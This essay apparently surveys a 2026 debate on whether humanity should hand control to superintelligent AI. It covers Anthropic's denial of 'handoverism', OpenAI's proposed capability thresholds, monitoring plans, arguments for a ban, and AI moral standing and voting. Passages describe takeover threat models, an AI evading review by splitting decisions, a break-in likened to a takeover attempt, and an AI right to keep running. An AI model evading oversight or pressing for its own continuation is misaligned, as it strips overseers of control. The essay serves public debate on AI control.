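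On 25 November Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that many people at Anthropic believed humanity should cede some decisions to superintelligent systems. According to the summary in Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, some employees associated with Amodei thought humans will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. An Anthropic spokesperson disputed this, saying that Amodei had consistently supported human oversight and that the company trains Claude to preserve it. In a post published the same day, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will.

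Axios repeated the claim in a follow-up, which Ya Libnan reprinted as *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026). People familiar with discussions at Anthropic told Axios that it is common there to believe AI will take over human decision-making. But the two reports conflate expecting this with wanting it. Axios also cited a company slide from several years ago that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The slide is weak evidence, partly because it is old and partly because "in a box" suggests that the AI is confined as much as "ruled" suggests that it is in charge.

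Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, compared the denial with Amodei's earlier public statements and found it consistent with them. The closest he found to a contradiction was a slide from a 2023 presentation on Anthropic's safety policy, and he doubts that it went through full company approval. He also cites Opus as a second source for this judgement, but Opus is one of Anthropic's own models and so not a neutral source. He wonders what the democratic control that Amodei wants would mean in practice.

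Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines handoverism as the belief that humanity should give an all-powerful AI ultimate control over the future of the species. He thinks Amodei's writing and much more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders make it reasonable to infer that Amodei supports it. The other leaders' statements could show that the view has influence at Anthropic, but they are weaker evidence of what Amodei himself believes. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports handover. Any such estimate depends on whether supporters include people like the lab employee, who would accept rule by AI but doesn't want it.

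Other researchers have rejected handover too. According to Mowshowitz, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, disavows the "silent consensus". If so, the consensus is incomplete even at the company Axios described. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, warns about the risks of a handoff and wants the government to receive reports on how much of AI development is automated. Such reports would be more useful than statements of belief, because a company's leaders could sincerely oppose a handover while their AI took on more and more of the company's research, as Claude did at Anthropic in 2026.

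Commercial motives make all the declarations harder to judge. Anthropic had gone public the week before the dispute, and Yeni Şafak reports that competitors privately worried that talk of ceding control would increase political opposition. Amodei accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. This is fair, since OpenAI also sells agents that work with little supervision. But he also says the companies' products hardly differ in this respect, so readers can't rely on Anthropic's words alone either.

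### What would keeping control require?

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* makes the most specific proposal from a company. OpenAI reasons that people might be unable to control even perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. It therefore wants evolving limits on how far superintelligence exceeds people. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first test would focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

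OpenAI would base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns probabilities p₁ to p_N to the words (or pieces of words) that actually come next, then:

Perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely words. A probability of 1 in 5 gives a perplexity of 5, so lower is better. Inspectors could calculate this easily if every company used the same unpublished text and the same units.

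However, a company can make a model much more useful without improving its perplexity, by giving it better tools or more time to think. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, depended heavily on the software around it. A limit on each model also wouldn't stop a company from running a hundred million copies. OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, which would have to cover these cases.

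Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works at OpenAI, would use AI to help people stay in control. In Mowshowitz's account of his plan, aligned AIs would monitor the others and stay far enough ahead of any misaligned ones to prevent them from becoming capable of endangering the world. Barak thinks the current path leads to a quick loss of control. His plan needs a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

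Competition makes every such plan harder. Suppose an AI takes an hour to prepare a decision and a manager takes another hour to review it. A company that reviews everything needs two hours for each decision, and a rival that reviews nothing needs one. If the AI becomes ten times faster and the review still takes an hour, they need 66 minutes and 6 minutes, so the company that reviews everything now takes 11 times as long as its rival. As AI gets faster, human oversight puts a company at a greater disadvantage in speed.

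If the careful company reviewed only one decision in 100, its average time would fall to 6.6 minutes, 10% longer than its rival's. People could then keep authority over goals and major decisions with fairly little delay, as long as they could tell which decisions were major. But an AI might evade review by splitting one large decision into a hundred small ones.

In fields where even a 10% disadvantage is decisive, as it might be in war or finance, people will keep control only if their rivals are bound by rules too. OpenAI wants shared standards for this reason, and complains that its September pause in training came "at a real competitive cost".

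Ball would go further, according to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a critical account of his lecture. He would restrict information about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalise the industry. He prefers agreements and incentives to direct regulation, because a ban might drive development underground. The Salient objects that his remedies could create a government-backed monopoly. Ball should take that objection seriously, because his launch post for OpenAI's AI Futures blog, *These Parchment Barriers*, treats the concentration of power as the largest long-run risk. Humanity could keep control of AI in this way while most people had no control over either the AI or the government.

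Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, has proposed thinking about healthy relations between unequal beings. People already live with relationships in which one person has far more power, such as a parent with a small child or a surgeon with an unconscious patient. These go well partly because the stronger person accepts duties, but also because a court can intervene and because the imbalance ends when the child grows up or the patient wakes.

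Superintelligence would remove most of those protections. People wouldn't grow up to match it, and only another AI could intervene. NDTV Profit reports that Elon Musk expects humans to become "like pet Labradors". A Labrador can have an excellent life, but its owner decides whether it breeds. Ngo's approach therefore relies heavily on the AI's character, which nobody can yet verify. The approach would still be useful well before superintelligence, because an AI adviser may know far more than its client even if the client can dismiss it. Doctors' duties to their patients might be a good model for this.

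### The case for not building it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like present methods. Developers train an AI until it behaves well rather than writing its goals directly, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training. Evolution, for example, selected people for having children, yet people invented contraception. A superintelligence with slightly wrong goals would probably use the land and energy people need to survive for something else, and if everyone died, developers couldn't learn from the mistake and try again.

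*more reactions to if anyone builds it everyone dies* quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who agrees with about 90% of the book. He disputes some steps in its argument but thinks several independent arguments lead to the same conclusions.

The argument's strongest point is that a failure would be final. It is less convincing as proof that extinction is nearly certain, because developers can practise on weaker systems first. How much that practice helps depends on whether weak systems fail in the same ways as strong ones. Christiano thinks the break-in at Hugging Face followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The main things missing were the ambition to take over completely and a view of humans as obstacles. Researchers can study this incident before the stakes are higher, but it also shows how far a failure can go before anyone stops it.

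Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He favours slowing down now, until companies and governments have the security and institutions to stop later if they must. Some politicians want to go further. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, called on Congress to "ban artificial superintelligence", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

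Mowshowitz reaches a similar conclusion by elimination. He thinks the AI companies' plans amount to letting AI take over and hoping it turns out well, and that the alternatives he has seen are either worse or too unstable to last. The only plan he knows that avoids these problems is not to build superintelligence, though he would welcome a better one.

He is probably right that people can't keep control of something vastly cleverer than themselves while racing one another to improve it. But companies could build AI slowly, up to a level that people can still check, and then stop until their methods improve. OpenAI's proposed limits would do this if companies enforced them strictly, and so would Barak's cap. Such a plan bans AI above a level that can be changed later, so it needs nearly the same inspections and international agreement as an outright ban.

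### Could a ban hold?

Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) states the usual objection, which is that slowing American companies could give China an advantage. Whether that fear would break a ban depends on how dangerous each government thinks the race is. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to a country and an equal share of a peaceful future is worth 50. Losing the race and an AI takeover are both worth 0. If r is the chance that a race ends in a takeover, breaking the ban while the other country keeps it is worth:

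100 × (1 − r)

This is less than 50 whenever r is above 50%. Christiano's estimate for the fastest route is almost exactly 50%, so two governments that read the evidence slightly differently could act in opposite ways. A government more afraid of losing what it already had would keep the ban at a lower risk.

But if the other country is already racing, staying out is worth 0, while joining in is worth 50 × (1 − r), because it gives an even chance of winning if there is no takeover. Racing therefore looks better unless takeover is certain. So two frightened governments can end up both keeping the ban or both racing towards a disaster they expect. Inspections matter because they let each side see that the other has stopped.

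There is some reason to doubt that countries would keep an agreement not to build such systems. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and ran a huge secret biological weapons programme anyway. Large data centres are easier to find than laboratories, but that may help only until dangerous systems need less hardware.

A company that builds very powerful AI and then delays using it also risks theft. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes Christiano's worry that someone might well steal the system or the techniques behind it. This is a strong reason to stop before building the system.

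Every future government would also have to uphold a permanent ban. If the ban had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 67% chance of lasting 20 years but only a 13% chance of lasting a century. A ban is therefore more plausible as a way to gain time. The AI Futures Project also treats its proposed delay until 2040 as temporary, since its researchers don't think people can prevent superintelligence forever (Axios' *First look* (2026)). The delay would harm sick people if superintelligence could have cured their diseases in the meantime, although narrower AI might find some of the cures.

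### A fixed ideal or a good halfway point?

A delay is useful only if people know what they want to do with it. Ball complains that people in San Francisco have plenty of positive visions of flying cars and nuclear fusion but none of how institutions will work. Wang wants a future in which everyone has "greater agency and empowerment". Hardly anyone would object to that goal, so it does little to settle what people should do with a delay.

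One approach is to design an ideal society and aim for it. The record of such designs is discouraging. Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516), which gave utopias their name, includes slavery. A design from 2026 might contain something that later generations find equally appalling, and AGI could make that flaw much harder to correct.

William MacAskill proposes aiming for "viatopia", an intermediate state from which society could reach a very good future. It would keep options open without requiring society to decide yet what that future should be. This might mean a low risk of catastrophe, no single group in charge, and enough freedom of argument for people to discover their mistakes. Toby Ord's proposed "long reflection" would need similar conditions, but a society could be in viatopia without stopping to deliberate for centuries.

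The case for waiting depends on the chance of getting through the wait without a disaster or a seizure of power. Suppose people who chose their final society today would have a 25% chance of choosing well, while people who waited would have a 60% chance. If the chance of getting through the wait is 90%, waiting succeeds 54% of the time. If it is only 40%, waiting succeeds 24% of the time, which is slightly worse than choosing today. Anyone who thinks a halfway state can't survive competition will therefore find viatopia unattractive, even if they are unsure of their own ideals.

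People also disagree about which options are worth keeping open. A religious community might consider some technologies so wrong that even leaving the choice to later generations would be a concession. The idea of viatopia is also of limited use in ordinary politics, since both a high-tax and a low-tax country could claim to be keeping options open.

A society can later lift a ban on superintelligence, but it can't reverse a permanent handover of power. Keeping control leaves the most options open if it works, but people who only appear to be in control may lose those options without making a choice. Someone who wants viatopia therefore has a reason to accept a long delay and a strong reason to oppose any permanent transfer of authority.

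### Would AI systems get a vote?

The discussion so far treats AI as a tool or a possible ruler, but it might also be something people could wrong. A being has moral standing if its interests matter for their own sake. Dogs have moral standing but can't vote. Companies can own property and sue, though few people think they can suffer. An AI could similarly have legal rights without moral standing, or the reverse.

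Nobody knows whether an AI system can feel anything. Asking one doesn't help much, because a model trained on human writing can describe pain convincingly whether or not it feels any.

Ball would let AI systems join the conversation about the future, but only if they accept that it is a human one. According to The Harvard Salient, his reason is that people built the civilisation that AI is entering. That isn't a very good reason, because an immigrant who became a citizen last week did nothing to build her new country, yet she has the same vote as someone whose family has lived there for centuries. A better reason is that people have to live with the results, but an AI with interests of its own could make the same claim.

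Even if AI systems deserved political rights, one vote for each running instance would be unworkable. About 155 million people voted in the American presidential election of 2024. A company that could run 160 million copies of its model on election day would outvote all of them. If running each copy just long enough to vote cost 10 cents, the company could decide the election for $16 million.

One vote for each model would avoid this but would encourage companies to release thousands of slightly different models. Two copies that had spent five years in different hospitals might also have different memories and opinions, so it could be unfair to count them as one voter. Votes tied to hardware would give more votes to whoever owned the most chips.

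A parliament could instead reserve a fixed share of seats for AI systems, say 5%, so that copying them would no longer increase their total influence. But whoever trained the models could still choose their political opinions, and could give the same opinions to a million systems, whereas parents influence only a few children, who may disagree with them.

Giving AIs legal protections seems safer than giving them votes, though copying causes problems for protections too. A right not to suffer cruel treatment adds little burden as the number of AIs grows, since owners can choose not to make them. A right to keep running would be harder to honour, because anyone who made a billion copies would create a permanent claim on enough electricity to run a billion machines. A government that granted that right would also have to control who could make copies. Until researchers understand AI minds better,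 a government could ban the treatment most likely to be cruel and appoint a human ombudsman to argue for AI systems in court.

Mistakes in either direction could be terrible. If AI systems have interests, people might mistreat billions of them while waiting for better evidence. If people give them votes too early, the companies that make them could take over by winning elections. A legislature can grant votes later, but once it does, it may never be able to revoke them, because the new voters could block any repeal.
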